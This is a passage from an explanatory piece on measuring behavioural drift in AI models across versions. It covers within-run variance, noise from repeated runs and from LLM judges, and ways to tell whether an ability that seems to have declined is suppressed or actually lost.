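Large samples don't help if the model's behaviour shifts from hour to hour. In Facchini's 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's bonus for elite degrees rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second half of a single run. Someone comparing two short runs could have mistaken this shift for a trend. Chen and colleagues handled the problem well in one of their tests, an opinion survey, by running each version twice. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June 2023, while the repeat runs differed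 on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change between versions was real.

Using another model to score answers adds noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two successive versions of Claude Sonnet judge other models' answers. When they judged the same answers again, the older version changed 5.2% of its verdicts on one test and the newer version changed 3.6%. Switching judges reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in the ranking. An unchanged model could therefore have dropped in the ranking because its judge had been updated.

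A decline that survives all these checks may still reflect suppression rather than loss of the ability. Anyone can test for this by trying other prompts, adding worked examples, or stripping away formatting before scoring. Stripping the formatting turned GPT-4's apparent collapse at programming into a gain. If the ability doesn't return, the observer has to inspect the model's hidden states or retrain it briefly, alongside a control that never had the ability. Both methods usually require the weights, so users of a commercial model can hardly ever show that an ability is gone, though they can sometimes show that it remains. Successive releases of open models are better suited to these tests, provided that the developer discloses which release was built from which, but *The Moving Target* compared only their scores.
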